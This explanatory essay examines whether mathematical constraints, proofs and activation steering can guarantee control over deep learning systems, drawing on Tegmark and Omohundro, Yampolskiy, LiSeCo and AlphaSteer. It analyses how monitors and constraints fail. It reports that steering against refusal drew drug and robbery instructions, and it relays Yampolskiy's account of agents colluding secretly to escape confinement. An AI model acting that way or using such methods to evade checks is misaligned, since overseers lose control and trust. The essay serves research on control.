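# Can mathematical constraints guarantee control over deep learning systems?

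## What is proposed, and what "cannot circumvent" would mean

A mathematical constraint on an AI system is a condition that people impose on the system's internal numbers, outputs or actions. They have a guarantee if they can prove that, under the constraint, a stated property holds in every case of a stated kind. Interest in guarantees arose because the usual methods of control rely on testing, which only covers the cases somebody thought to try. Companies that build large AI models train them, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, and then test how they behave. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) complains that red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and similar evaluations give evidence of safety under specific conditions but don't prove safety beyond them. Some researchers therefore look for constraints that an AI system could not circumvent however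 capable it became. Others think the search is hopeless for the most capable systems.

Most of today's prominent AI systems use deep learning, which means they are built around a neural network with many layers. What a constraint can achieve depends on how such networks work.

### Networks, probes and agents

A neural network is a function that takes in a list of numbers representing an image, a sentence or other input, and computes another list of numbers. The result depends on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers set by training. A large language model has billions of them. The training program starts with random weights, runs the network on examples, and measures the error with a formula called the loss. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process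 many times. Nobody writes the rules that the network ends up following. Training also rarely brings the loss to its lowest possible value, so a trained network may not do exactly what its objective rewarded.

*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as a chain of functions. An embedding layer E turns a text t, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), into lists of numbers, h₁ = E(t). Each later layer transforms the previous layer's output, so h₂ = B₂(h₁), h₃ = B₃(h₂), and so on to the last layer. A readout function converts the final lists into a probability for each possible next token, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The lists h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on are the network's activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

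Researchers can search a network's activations for traces of what it is processing. Their simplest tool is the linear probe, a weighted sum of activations. If a layer's activations for some sentence are (2, −1, 3) and the probe's weights are (0.5, 1, 0.2), the score is 1 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.6, and a score above a chosen threshold might count as a sign of positive sentiment. Real probes use thousands of activations, and researchers fit the weights to labelled examples, so a probe has an error rate. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, Beaglehole and colleagues' best single-layer logistic probe (a linear probe with its score converted to a probability) recognised invented facts in answers to questions with 92.8% accuracy. When they reused directions found on question answering to detect invented facts more generally, accuracy was 71.0%. Such a difference between the cases used to fit or test a system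 and the cases it handles in use is called a distribution shift.

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software acts on that text. The model writes a command, a program executes it and returns the result as new input, and the model writes another command. The model's outputs are therefore actions that change things outside the network, and those changes affect its next input.

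### The form of a guarantee

A guarantee is a statement that a property P holds for every case in a set X, provided that every assumption in a list A is true.

Take a network that outputs a single number z, and add one step after it:

clip(z) = min(1, max(0, z))

The clipping step returns 0 if z is below 0, 1 if z is above 1, and z itself otherwise. These cases cover every real number, so the result always lies between 0 and 1. Here X is the set of all real numbers z, P is "the result lies in [0, 1]", and A includes the assumptions that z is a real number and that the clipping step runs, as written, on everything that leaves the system. The proof does not depend on the network's weights, so it holds after any retraining and for a network of any size.

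In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark (2023), a physicist at MIT who also works on AI, describes a richer example. He and Ziming Liu trained a small network to add binary numbers. An automatic procedure then analysed the trained network and produced a Python program that uses the same method, adding digit by digit with carrying. They put the program into Dafny, a programming language that comes with a verifier, and proved that it adds all numbers correctly. Because X is infinite, no amount of testing could cover every input, as the proof does. But the proof is about the extracted program. To extend it to the network, one would also have to prove that the network and the program agree on every input.

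A specification is a formal statement of acceptable behaviour, such as "the output is the sum of the inputs". A verifier is a program that checks whether a network or an action meets a specification, and a certificate is a record of the result that others can recheck. Both examples above are worst-case guarantees, which allow no exceptions inside X. The probe's 92.8% is an average-case prediction, which describes typical behaviour and allows exceptions.

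Language models complicate the choice of P because they sample their words at random. Perrier adds that noisy training leaves error in their weights, and that a formal guarantee about outputs has to cover both sources of uncertainty. P may then have to be a statement about probability, for instance that the chance of a harmful answer is below one in a million. Perrier considers probabilistic bounds more practical for these models than absolute ones. A certificate can also be a statistical bound with a stated confidence.

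### When the constraint holds and control fails

Suppose hospital software multiplies the clipped number by the largest dose a pump can deliver. An output of 1 respects the constraint but may kill a patient. The clipped outputs can also carry information. In the common 32-bit format for numbers, about a billion values lie between 0 and 1, enough for each output to encode nearly four letters. If another program decodes them, the network can pass any message a few letters at a time. Both are unconstrained routes, meaning ways to reach a harmful result while the constraint still holds.

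In an assumption failure, the proof is correct, but the guarantee does not apply because one of the proof's assumptions is false. For example, computer operations such as dividing zero by zero produce a special value called "not a number", which common clipping routines let through. An engineer might also delete the clipping line during an update.

The two failures need different repairs. To guard against assumption failure, designers can monitor the assumptions or find a proof that needs fewer of them. Closing an unconstrained route requires a stronger property P, and a sufficient P is hard to write down. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who holds that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, argues against using obedience as P in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), because orders can conflict, human language is ambiguous, and a machine can satisfy the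 wording of a request in a perverse way. A property about consequences also needs a world model, a formal description of how actions affect the world. The approach known as guaranteed safe AI therefore combines a specification, a world model and a verifier.

Pressure on a constraint can come from inputs. An attacker who chooses what the network reads will search for cases outside X, and ordinary change in the world can produce such cases without an attacker. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, gives the standard example in his slides on safety engineering (Dietterich, 2025): learning theory provides statistical guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. The guarantees therefore assume that the distribution stays the same, and a new hospital, road or user can make that assumption false.

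Training can also undermine a constraint that depends on the network's weights, because it changes them. A probe fitted to an earlier version of the network reads a particular direction in the activations, and further training can change what that direction represents. Clipping to [0, 1] still holds after further training because its proof doesn't depend on the weights. But if training rewards some downstream effect, the network can learn to produce that effect with values inside the range.

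The system's own choice of actions matters most for agents. An agent with permission to edit files may be able to edit the file that contains the clipping step. In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy discussed a recent incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By his account, thousands of agents worked together for four months to break out of their confinement, used hidden forums to communicate, and did not report one another to humans for going against instructions. The agents' own behaviour would have caused an assumption failure in any safety argument that took their confinement for granted.

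The claim that a system cannot circumvent a constraint is therefore much stronger than the claim that a guarantee exists. It requires the assumptions to stay true whatever inputs arrive, however training changes the weights, and whatever the system does. It also requires every route to the harm in question to violate P. A theorem still holds under its assumptions as a system becomes more capable, but the system may find more ways to make those assumptions false and more routes to the harm that do not violate P.

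### Theorems, hardness assumptions and physical facts

The limit on the clipped output is guaranteed by a theorem, so no amount of intelligence will produce a clipped number greater than 1. Many practical safeguards have weaker support. For example, a chip might run only programs with the manufacturer's digital signature. A forger could in principle try every possible key, so the chip's protection depends on a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that no fast method exists for some computational problem. If the belief is false, the protection fails even if the engineers built everything as designed, and a very capable AI might discover the fast method. The same assumptions can also work against the people in charge. Yampolskiy remarked in the interview that agents who want to communicate secretly have access to the same encryption as everyone else, and that it is fairly reliable.

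Other constraints rest on physical facts. A computer with no cable and no radio cannot send a file over the internet, and a motor cannot deliver more energy than its supply provides. Such a constraint is only as reliable as the description of the device. If the computer has a radio that nobody listed, the constraint never applied to it, even though the physics is correct.

Real safeguards usually combine these supports, and an adversary needs to defeat only one of them. For example, a laboratory door might open only for a signed command. Its security would then depend on a theorem about the logic of the lock's program, a hardness assumption about the signature, and physical facts about the steel.

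### Theory as a prerequisite

Mikhail Belkin, a machine learning theorist at the University of California San Diego, calls a fundamental mathematical theory of deep learning "a prerequisite for managing risk" in his 2023 essay *The Necessity of Machine Learning Theory in Mitigating AI Risk*, as quoted in Imbue's *Can we develop theoretical explanations for today’s AI systems?* (2023). The essay appeared in the September 2024 issue of the *ACM/IMS Journal of Data Science* (Beebe, 2024). Belkin finds it hard to see how anyone could control such complex systems, or counter them in adversarial situations, without knowing their principles. He also thinks the theory is attainable, because he believes deep learning succeeds through fundamental patterns in data rather than lucky coincidences in particular cases. In a talk abstract published by the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM, 2024), he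 again described such a theory as necessary for a successful AI transition and possibly within reach.

Belkin uses "theory" to mean identifying precise, measurable quantities and describing their patterns mathematically, as in physics and engineering. He expressly distinguishes this from proving rigorous theorems. Such a theory yields mainly average-case predictions, and predicting a system's behaviour does not constrain it, just as predicting an eclipse does not constrain the moon. The theory could, however, support the assumptions in a guarantee, for example by giving a reason to think that a feature will stay where a probe is set up to detect it after further training. A programme that some theorists now call learning mechanics has a similar aim.

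Whether theory is a prerequisite depends on the constraint. The clipping step requires no understanding of the network. Engineers also ran steam engines for about a century before Sadi Carnot began the theory of heat engines in 1824, and they managed some of the risks, though boilers kept exploding. Belkin's claim is strongest for safeguards that work inside the network, where designers have to know what the numbers represent before they can constrain them.

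His later research gives an idea of what a measurable quantity looks like and what it is good for. Beaglehole and colleagues, among them Belkin, fit a nonlinear predictor f to a network's activations so that it recognises some concept, such as harmful content. For each example x they compute the gradient ∇f(x), which lists how much the prediction would change if each entry of x rose slightly. They then form the average gradient outer product,

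M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

a matrix whose leading eigenvectors are the directions in the activations to which the prediction is most sensitive. As few as 64 labelled prompts suffice for a concept. Detectors built from these directions in several layers of Llama-3.1-8B reached 93.8% accuracy on the question-answering test for invented facts, against 65.2% for GPT-4o, a much larger model of the time, when the researchers simply asked it to judge. On another test for invented facts the best detectors managed only 68.4%.

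The same directions can also change a model's behaviour. Beaglehole and colleagues added a multiple of a concept's direction to the activations while the model ran, which pushed it towards that concept. One combination, of harmfulness and Shakespearean English, led the model to produce social security numbers that online verification services accepted as valid. The work appeared in *Science* in February 2026, and UC San Diego (2026) presented it as both a way to make models more reliable and a source of potential vulnerabilities. Measurement has so far produced a useful monitor and a tool attackers could use, but no worst-case guarantee.

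### Proof as a limit on any intelligence

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, a researcher at Beneficial AI Research, argue that people can control even a hostile superintelligence if they run only systems that carry a proof of compliance with human requirements. Their premise is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do "what's provably impossible".

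The scheme relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. Finding one can be very hard, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length allowed, but checking one is quick. A checker for Metamath, a formal language for writing out mathematical proofs in full detail, takes about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. An untrusted AI may therefore write both a program and the proof that the program meets its specification, because the checker will reject a wrong proof whatever the AI's motives. People write the specification, with AI assistance, and the AI never writes the checker. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to take over finding proofs before long, and AI's progress in mathematics has since borne this out.

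Around this core, Tegmark and Omohundro describe a layered infrastructure. Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a proof of its own compliance, and provably compliant hardware runs only such software. Provable contracts extend the idea to physical actions by having secure hardware in a drone, a DNA synthesis machine or a chip factory check a formal condition before the device acts. If a terrorist group tried to release a virus with AI's help, such checks would apply at every stage. The design program would not output a pathogen, the processors would not run an uncertified program, the synthesis machine would not start, and the drones would not fly. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the strength of the hardware guarantees to that of physical law, saying that the hardware could no more run forbidden code than the universe could contain a perpetual motion machine.

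Most of the deployed systems in this plan would not be neural networks, because Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" to verify easily. They call this part of their vision controversial. Networks would discover methods, as in the addition example, and AI would then rewrite those methods as ordinary code that is better suited to proof. They think the code need not perform worse than the network, because the strength of networks lies in learning. Tegmark also expects that most of a large language model's weights store facts, which would leave a much smaller body of algorithms to verify. As of 2023, nobody had shown that extracting code in this way works for anything like a whole language model. If it does not work, the plan gives no guarantee about the networks that people use.

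Tegmark and Omohundro go further and call their approach probably the only path to safety. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem. If a statement is true in every model of a set of axioms (every situation that fits them), it can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, some situation that fits the axioms violates it. They argue that because computers have finitely many states, a powerful AI may well find the violation, and a malicious one will exploit it.

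This argument overlooks two possibilities. First, a proof that a system is safe may exist but be too long for anyone to write down, since a machine with 300 bits of memory already has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. Second, the axioms describe the world incompletely, so they may permit a violation that the real world does not. A more modest point, which Tegmark and Omohundro also make, still holds. Even if the world happens to be safe, without a proof people may lack a very good reason to believe it is.

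The larger difficulty is that a proof of impossibility applies to a formal model of a device, and the real device may differ from the model. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge this gap in their list of open problems, which includes bounds on the error that arises when a mathematical model stands in for a physical system, proofs that a device will detect every physically possible form of tampering, and sensors with provable accuracy. In each of these areas, an assumption could fail.

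A constraint also leaves open the routes it does not cover. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but they also warn that AI will probably be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail. If an AI bribed an employee to log in with a valid password, the specification would still be satisfied.

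### The case that full control is impossible

Yampolskiy begins by arguing that computer scientists usually establish that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and that nobody has done so for the control of highly capable AI. He defines the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", and concludes that the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI". Some of his supporting arguments draw on undecidability, the fact that no program can answer certain questions correctly about all programs.

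Yampolskiy focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because he reasons that a solution for the hardest version would cover the easier ones. But if the hardest version has no solution, simpler systems may still have one, and he grants that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable. In the 2026 interview, he extended the point to narrow tools in general. The developers of a program that books flights can list what might go wrong, such as a departure date after the arrival date, and test for it. He argued that nobody can make such a list for a system that does novel physics.

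Someone who proposes a guarantee must show that one design is safe in every case, while Yampolskiy must show that every design fails in some case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, objected to declarations of impossibility because they cover every possible mind, so a single counterexample refutes them. Yudkowsky also distinguished between impossibility proved mathematically from stated axioms and impossibility in the sense of "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy says that he is after the mathematical kind. He states in his introduction that the control problem is not solvable, but concedes in the next section that its status is not known "with any degree of confidence".

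In the interview, Yampolskiy compared the search for control to the search for perpetual motion. Developers would be trying to build a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however capable the AI becomes, whoever attacks it and however much it improves itself. Tegmark and Omohundro also use perpetual motion as an analogy, but for what an AI behind provable hardware could not achieve. Yampolskiy's claim has weaker support than the impossibility of perpetual motion, which follows from conservation of energy. In the interview he appealed mainly to experience with complex software, and that experience has exceptions. One is seL4, an operating system core cited by Tegmark and Omohundro, which people formally proved to have certain properties after enormous effort. Those proofs cover only the stated properties under stated assumptions, so they don't guarantee that nothing will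 ever go wrong.

Yampolskiy also told the podcast that he knew of no paper in which anyone claims to have a mechanism for controlling superintelligence. That may be fair if he meant working prototypes, but if he also meant proposals, he overlooked Tegmark and Omohundro's, which they present as a way for people to control superintelligence.

Much of the disagreement concerns how small a risk has to be. Dietterich describes safety engineering as first identifying a socially acceptable risk, for example one death in a hundred million hours of freeway driving, and then designing a system to meet it. Yampolskiy replies that partial safety has no meaning where the possible harm is existential. That is too strong, since a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe is plainly better than one in ten. But his worry has some force because small risks accumulate, so a bound on the risk of a single action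 is of little use without knowing how many actions the system will take. If each of a million independent decisions carries a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

The two camps are closer on policy than their theories suggest. Tegmark would make it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as the law forbids selling drugs whose side effects nobody has measured. Yampolskiy would permanently ban general superintelligence but allow narrow tools. Both rules would forbid a general superintelligence today, but only Tegmark's includes a condition for lifting the ban.

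## Correcting a network's activations while it runs

Clipping limits a network's output numbers, but no simple limit on those numbers corresponds to a property such as the toxicity of a text. Some researchers therefore place the limit inside the network, on its activations, where a linear probe may be able to detect such a property. They use activation steering, which adds a list of numbers to a layer's activations while the network runs. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so it needs no retraining, and developers can change or remove it at any time. Many versions, including the one by Beaglehole and colleagues, add the same list for every input. Others calculate the list from the current activations, which makes it possible to prove where the corrected activations will end up.

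### Reading a concept from the activations

Most steering methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that networks represent a concept approximately as a direction in the space of activations. If so, a weighted sum of activations can show how strongly the concept is present. Steering also requires that moving the activations along that direction changes the concept in the network's output. A probe's accuracy in detecting the concept is not evidence that steering can change it.

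Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, treat the probe as a sensor, like those in an engineering control system:

ζ = Wᵀh + b

Here h is the list of activations at some layer, Wᵀh is their sum weighted by the probe's weights W, and b is a constant. The result ζ is the probe's reading, such as how negative a text is or how fast a robot is moving.

Researchers fit W and b to labelled examples beforehand, and they can find the direction in several ways. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) lists five: linear regression, logistic regression, principal components analysis, the gradient-based method of Beaglehole and colleagues, and subtracting the average activations of examples without the concept from the average of those with it. These methods can give different directions for the same concept, and a guarantee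 covers only the direction that the designers chose.

### The smallest correction

Suppose the designers allow readings between ζmin and ζmax, and the current reading is too high. They want a correction u that brings the reading down to ζmax and otherwise disturbs the activations as little as possible. Adding u to h changes the reading by Wᵀu, so u must satisfy

Wᵀu = ζmax − ζ

Any u is the sum of a multiple of W, written cW, and a part v perpendicular to W. Because Wᵀv = 0, the part v has no effect on the reading and only makes u longer, so the shortest correction has v = 0. That leaves c‖W‖² = ζmax − ζ, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squares of W's entries, and therefore

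u = (ζmax − ζ) W / ‖W‖²

If the reading is too low, ζmin takes the place of ζmax. If it is already in the band, u is zero.

Take W = (3, 4), b = 0, h = (2, 1) and ζmax = 5. The reading is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, which is 5 too high. Since ‖W‖² = 9 + 16 = 25, the correction is

u = (5 − 10) × (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.6, −0.8)

The corrected activations are (1.4, 0.2), and the new reading is 4.2 + 0.8 = 5, which is exactly the limit. Lowering only the first activation could also bring the reading to 5, but that activation would have to fall by about 1.67, which is a larger change than u, whose length is 1.

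Steering with a fixed list is less precise. Adding (−0.6, −0.8) to every input's activations would lower every reading by 5. A reading of 10 would fall to 5 as intended, but a reading of 40 would stay far too high at 35, and a reading of 3, which was already harmless, would drop to −2.

The formula clips a single weighted sum, so the corrected reading always equals min(ζmax, max(ζmin, ζ)). This gives a worst-case guarantee, where X contains every possible list of activations and P is the property that the corrected reading lies in the band. The guarantee assumes that W is not all zeros, that the correction runs at the chosen layer, and that rounding errors are negligible. As with clipping, the proof holds for any network.

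### LiSeCo

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) applied this correction to language models in *LiSeCo* (Linear Semantic Control). They use "control" only for methods that guarantee where the activations will be, and "steering" for methods that push them in a promising direction without a guarantee.

They use logistic probes, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the weighted sum into a probability, for example that the text is toxic. If the designers set a ceiling p on that probability, the weighted sum may not exceed ln(p/(1 − p)), and the correction becomes

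u = (ln(p/(1 − p)) − Wᵀh) W / ‖W‖²

whenever the estimate is above p. A ceiling of 0.5 corresponds to a weighted sum of 0, and a ceiling of 0.005 to about −5.3.

They tested the method on three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Mistral-7B. The tasks were to make text less toxic, make it less negative, and switch from English to Spanish. For toxicity, they scored 30,000 online comments with an existing classifier and trained a separate probe at each layer to predict the scores. Training took about two minutes per layer, and in one test 250 examples gave reasonable accuracy. On texts not used in training, the probes in the middle layers reached about 90% accuracy for toxicity, over 80% for sentiment and nearly 100% for language.

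During generation, the program checks the reading after each layer from layer 8 onwards and corrects it if necessary. Cheng and Amo Alonso tried narrow bands centred on values from 0.01 to 0.99. The corrected readings fell inside the band for all three models and all three tasks. The theorem already implied this result, so it mainly confirms that the code works.

The test of the generated text is more informative. For toxicity and sentiment, Cheng and Amo Alonso gave the models harmless ten-word openings, half of which had led the uncorrected model to write something toxic or negative. The classifiers that had labelled the training texts then scored the new continuations. Lower ceilings led to fewer toxic or negative continuations, but even the most extreme settings did not eliminate them. Only the language task covered the full range from 0 to 1.

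LiSeCo did this without making the text much less natural. Cheng and Amo Alonso measured naturalness by perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns the text low probability. LiSeCo reduced negativity about as much as the best rival method, and it left the scores and perplexity of continuations that would have been harmless without it about the same. The rival methods intervene on every input, and several of them made harmless text less natural.

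### Why the reading can be right and the text wrong

The theorem covers only the probe's reading, but users care about the text. According to Cheng and Amo Alonso, limiting the reading would also limit the text if, for every possible list of activations, the reading at the corrected layer equaled the score that the finished output would receive. They call such assumptions strong and say that these rarely hold in practice. If the condition held, a single weighted sum at the corrected layer would already capture everything the remaining layers do to the attribute. Language models also choose words at random, so the same activations can lead to a polite sentence or a rude one.

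Sensor error is the most obvious way for the condition to fail. Suppose that 1% of a model's texts are toxic and that a probe is 90% accurate on both toxic and harmless texts. Out of 1,000 texts, it would miss one of the ten toxic ones and wrongly flag 99 harmless ones, so 99 of the 108 corrections would be applied to harmless texts. The toxicity labels can also be wrong, because another neural network assigned them.

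The probes that serve as sensors work less well on text unlike their training data. Cheng and Amo Alonso used probes trained on sentences from news, travel guides and textbooks to steer models into continuing other kinds of English text in Spanish. A language classifier then estimated the probability that each continuation was Spanish. For Gemma, the average fell from 0.91 on familiar kinds of text to 0.82 on poems, 0.61 on European Parliament proceedings and 0.29 on computer code. Llama and Mistral stayed above 0.98 on poems and proceedings, and averaged 0.89 and 0.93 on code.

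Gemma often wrote in French or Portuguese instead, probably because the probe had only learned to tell English from Spanish, so nothing in its training would have placed French on the English side. The paper describes its guarantees as holding for data like the training data. Strictly, the bound on the probe's reading holds for any activations, since it follows from algebra, but distribution shift breaks the connection between the reading and the language of the text.

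A concept may also have more than one direction. In the example above, suppose a second direction V = (4, −3) carries some of the same information as W. Because V is perpendicular to W, the correction doesn't change the second reading, Vᵀh, which is 8 − 3 = 5 before the correction and 5.6 − 0.6 = 5 after it. V is therefore an unconstrained route, and a later layer that uses it can still produce the unwanted text even though the first reading is exactly at its limit. Designers could correct along both directions or try concept erasure, which aims to remove every linear trace of a concept. Either approach requires them to know what the later layers use.

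Those later layers transform the corrected activations in ways that are hard to predict and combine them with information from earlier words, so an insult in the prompt can affect the next word even if the current activations look harmless. This may be why LiSeCo worked less well when the prompt already showed the unwanted attribute. In the language task, for instance, Gemma took several words to switch from English to Spanish.

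Correcting many layers works better than correcting one, because each correction can counteract what the previous layer did. When Cheng and Amo Alonso corrected only one layer, the average probability of Spanish was between 0.40 and 0.78, depending on the model and the layer. Correcting every layer from layer 8 onwards raised it to 0.99 for Llama and Mistral and 0.92 for Gemma.

Even when the correction was applied at the last layer, where only the readout function comes between it and the choice of word, the averages were just 0.40 to 0.45. So the failure cannot be due only to later layers undoing the correction. The direction that best reveals the language of a text is not necessarily the one that determines the next word.

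### Corrections chosen layer by layer

Ideally, Cheng and Amo Alonso would choose all the corrections together, accounting for how each one affects later layers. They would look for the set with the smallest total size, Σ‖uₜ‖², that keeps every layer's reading in its band. But the layers are too complicated for a formula to give the answer, and searching for it would slow down every word the model produces. LiSeCo therefore finds the smallest correction for each layer separately.

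The guarantee holds with this shortcut, because each reading still ends up in its band. But the total disturbance may no longer be as small as possible. A small correction at layer 10 might lead to a large one at layer 11, even though a different correction at layer 10 would have kept both small.

The choice of layers also affects the quality of the text. When Cheng and Amo Alonso corrected all layers instead of starting at layer 8, perplexity rose from 11.0 to 21.5 for Llama and from 11.8 to 41.8 for Mistral, with no gain in Spanish. Gemma's perplexity hardly changed. Cheng and Amo Alonso suggest that corrections to early layers can do more damage because those layers are still processing the input's meaning.

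### Steering hundreds of concepts

LiSeCo's experiments covered three attributes. The *Science* study by Beaglehole and colleagues shows much more broadly how often moving activations along a direction changes behaviour. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, it covered 512 concepts in five classes: fears, experts, moods, favourite places and personas. The concepts ranged from a fear of buttons to the persona of the mathematician Ada Lovelace. To find the direction for "conspiracy theorist", for example, the researchers compared the activations for 100 prompts about conspiracies with those for 100 unrelated prompts.

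UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on a single A100, a specialised AI chip. The experiments used open models such as Llama and DeepSeek, and steering also worked in Chinese and Hindi. It improved a model's translation of code from Python to C++. The researchers could not test closed models such as Claude because outsiders have no access to their activations. They found that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable", which suggests that larger size alone will not stop the approach from working.

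These results support the claim that directions often affect behaviour, but they provide no guarantee. The researchers choose the strength of the push for each concept and model, and the method doesn't require the reading to fall in a particular range. Anyone who can edit the activations can also use steering to disable a safeguard. When the researchers weakened the concept of refusal, one model gave instructions for using cocaine, and when they strengthened "anti-refusal", a model explained how to rob a bank.

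The same directions can also be used for monitoring, by reading the activations without changing them. In the earlier experiments by Beaglehole and colleagues, better detectors reduced the loss from distribution shift. For general detection of invented facts, combining several layers gave up to 84.6% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for the best single-layer logistic probe. On a test of truthfulness, however, their detector outperformed GPT-4o's judgement only when it used the activations of a model with 70 billion weights, and not with the 8-billion version.

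Correction can interfere with monitoring. After a correction, the reading is in the band regardless of the text, so it can't be used to detect problems. Engineers who want both have to record the reading before they correct the activations.

### Side effects and the null-space condition

Changing activations to suppress one kind of behaviour can impair others. In the running example, the correction unintentionally lowers a feature equal to the first activation from 2 to 1.4. It leaves a feature unchanged only if the feature's direction is perpendicular to W.

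*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured how severe such side effects can be in a common defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. The defence adds a refusal vector r to the model's activations. This vector is the average activation for prompts that the model refuses minus the average for prompts that it answers. Adding r makes the model more likely to refuse harmless prompts as well as jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B answered 92.4% of a set of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, but only 4% with r added.

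AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with Δh, where Δ is a matrix, so that the addition depends on the prompt's activations h. The researchers collect the activations of many benign prompts as the columns of a matrix H_b and require that

ΔH_b = 0

The null-space condition requires Δ to turn each benign activation in the sample into a list of zeros, so steering leaves those activations unchanged. Subject to this condition, Δ is then fitted by least squares to bring Δh as close as possible to r for a sample of malicious prompts.

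Suppose each prompt has two activations, and benign prompts always have equal ones, such as (2, 2) or (5, 5). A malicious prompt might have (3, 1), the sum of a benign part (2, 2) and a remainder (1, −1). If Δ maps every equal pair to zero and the remainder to r, the malicious prompt gets the full refusal vector and benign prompts get nothing.

In the same example, steering would fail on some malicious prompts. A malicious prompt with activations (4, 4) would receive no correction, because the condition rules out any correction on the benign line. A prompt with activations (1, 3) has the remainder (−1, 1), which Δ turns into −r, so steering would make the model less likely to refuse it. An attacker who knew Δ could search for prompts of either kind.

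If the condition held exactly, it would also hold for every weighted sum of the sampled benign activations. But a varied sample can contain as many independent activation lists as a list has entries (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B), and then the only matrix that satisfies the condition is zero, which never steers anything. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the directions in which benign activations are smallest as if benign prompts did not use them. In practice, ΔH_b is only close to zero, so the guarantee is approximate, and they have to measure how good the approximation is.

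They tested it by applying seven kinds of jailbreak to 100 harmful questions, and GPT-4o judged whether the models had resisted the attacks. They also measured usefulness with four tests: one of answering harmless questions, one of following instructions, and two sets of mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of attacks resisted, then the average usefulness score.

| Model | No steering | Fixed refusal vector | AlphaSteer |
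|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 / 67.1 | 100.0 / 29.1 | 91.9 / 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 / 77.6 | 100.0 / 19.7 | 97.3 / 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7 / 63.8 | 99.4 / 2.4 | 98.2 / 62.4 |

AlphaSteer blocked most attacks while preserving nearly all the models' usefulness. Another method, which adds the refusal vector only when a prompt looks malicious, scored zero on both sets of mathematics problems with all three models. Sheng and colleagues think it misclassified the problems as malicious prompts.

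Even with this protection, Llama-3.1-8B resisted only 63% of one family of attacks, called Cipher. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know how well the method works on larger models or on models trained to reason at length. The null-space condition protects only benign prompts. It does not guarantee that the model will refuse malicious ones, since even a matrix of zeros satisfies it.

### Governing a system nobody fully understands

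Amo Alonso and Pavone reply to the objection that nobody knows what the later layers do. In the mid-twentieth century, they point out, engineers learned to run aircraft, power grids and chemical plants safely without being able to describe them completely. They measured a few important quantities while the system ran and corrected them through feedback. On this view, a system's behaviour can be governed "without being fully understood", and the same approach could work for AI. Retraining alone won't suffice, they argue, because nobody can list in advance all the situations a model will meet, whereas feedback responds to each situation as it arises.

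One proposal divides a model's operation into four nested processes, each of which could have its own controller. Information moves between the words of a text, activations pass from layer to layer, the model produces its output step by step, and it exchanges messages or actions with the world. LiSeCo acts on the activations as they pass between layers. The exchange with the world is the hardest to control, because a controller there can observe only the model's actions and influence it only through new inputs. Sampling can at least estimate which outputs those inputs can produce.

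The historical argument is a good reply to the claim that control requires complete understanding. But an engine's feedback system differs from LiSeCo in what it measures. A speed governor measures the shaft's speed, so if its correction is too weak, the next measurement shows it. LiSeCo measures and corrects the same weighted sum, and never measures the toxicity of the finished text. A thermostat with its heater attached to the thermometer would similarly keep the thermometer at 20 degrees however cold the room got. Scoring the text as it is generated and adjusting the band accordingly would base the feedback on the output, although the score would come from another fallible classifier.

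Engines also face no opponents who study their sensors, and no further training that changes what a sensor reads.

Amo Alonso and Pavone describe their framework as far from finished. So far, researchers have designed each controller separately, although a correction in one process changes the conditions under which the others work. Nobody has combined all four controllers. Amo Alonso and Pavone also want sensors that compute more than weighted sums, and models designed for control from the start.

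Two applications of LiSeCo's formula suggest that it works on more than one kind of model. It made Llama-3-8B's text less negative while keeping the text about as natural as before. In a simulator, it made a robot running the π0.5 control model move more slowly, and the robot still completed its tasks as often as without the correction.

Feedback is better suited to the robot, because anyone can compare the sensor's reading with the robot's actual speed. Engineers can measure the sensor's error, set the band lower to allow for it, and notice when the error grows. They could also limit the speed at the motors, without looking inside the network. No instrument measures toxicity or deception directly, so the sensor is hardest to check where people most need it.

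## Erasing information from a network's representation

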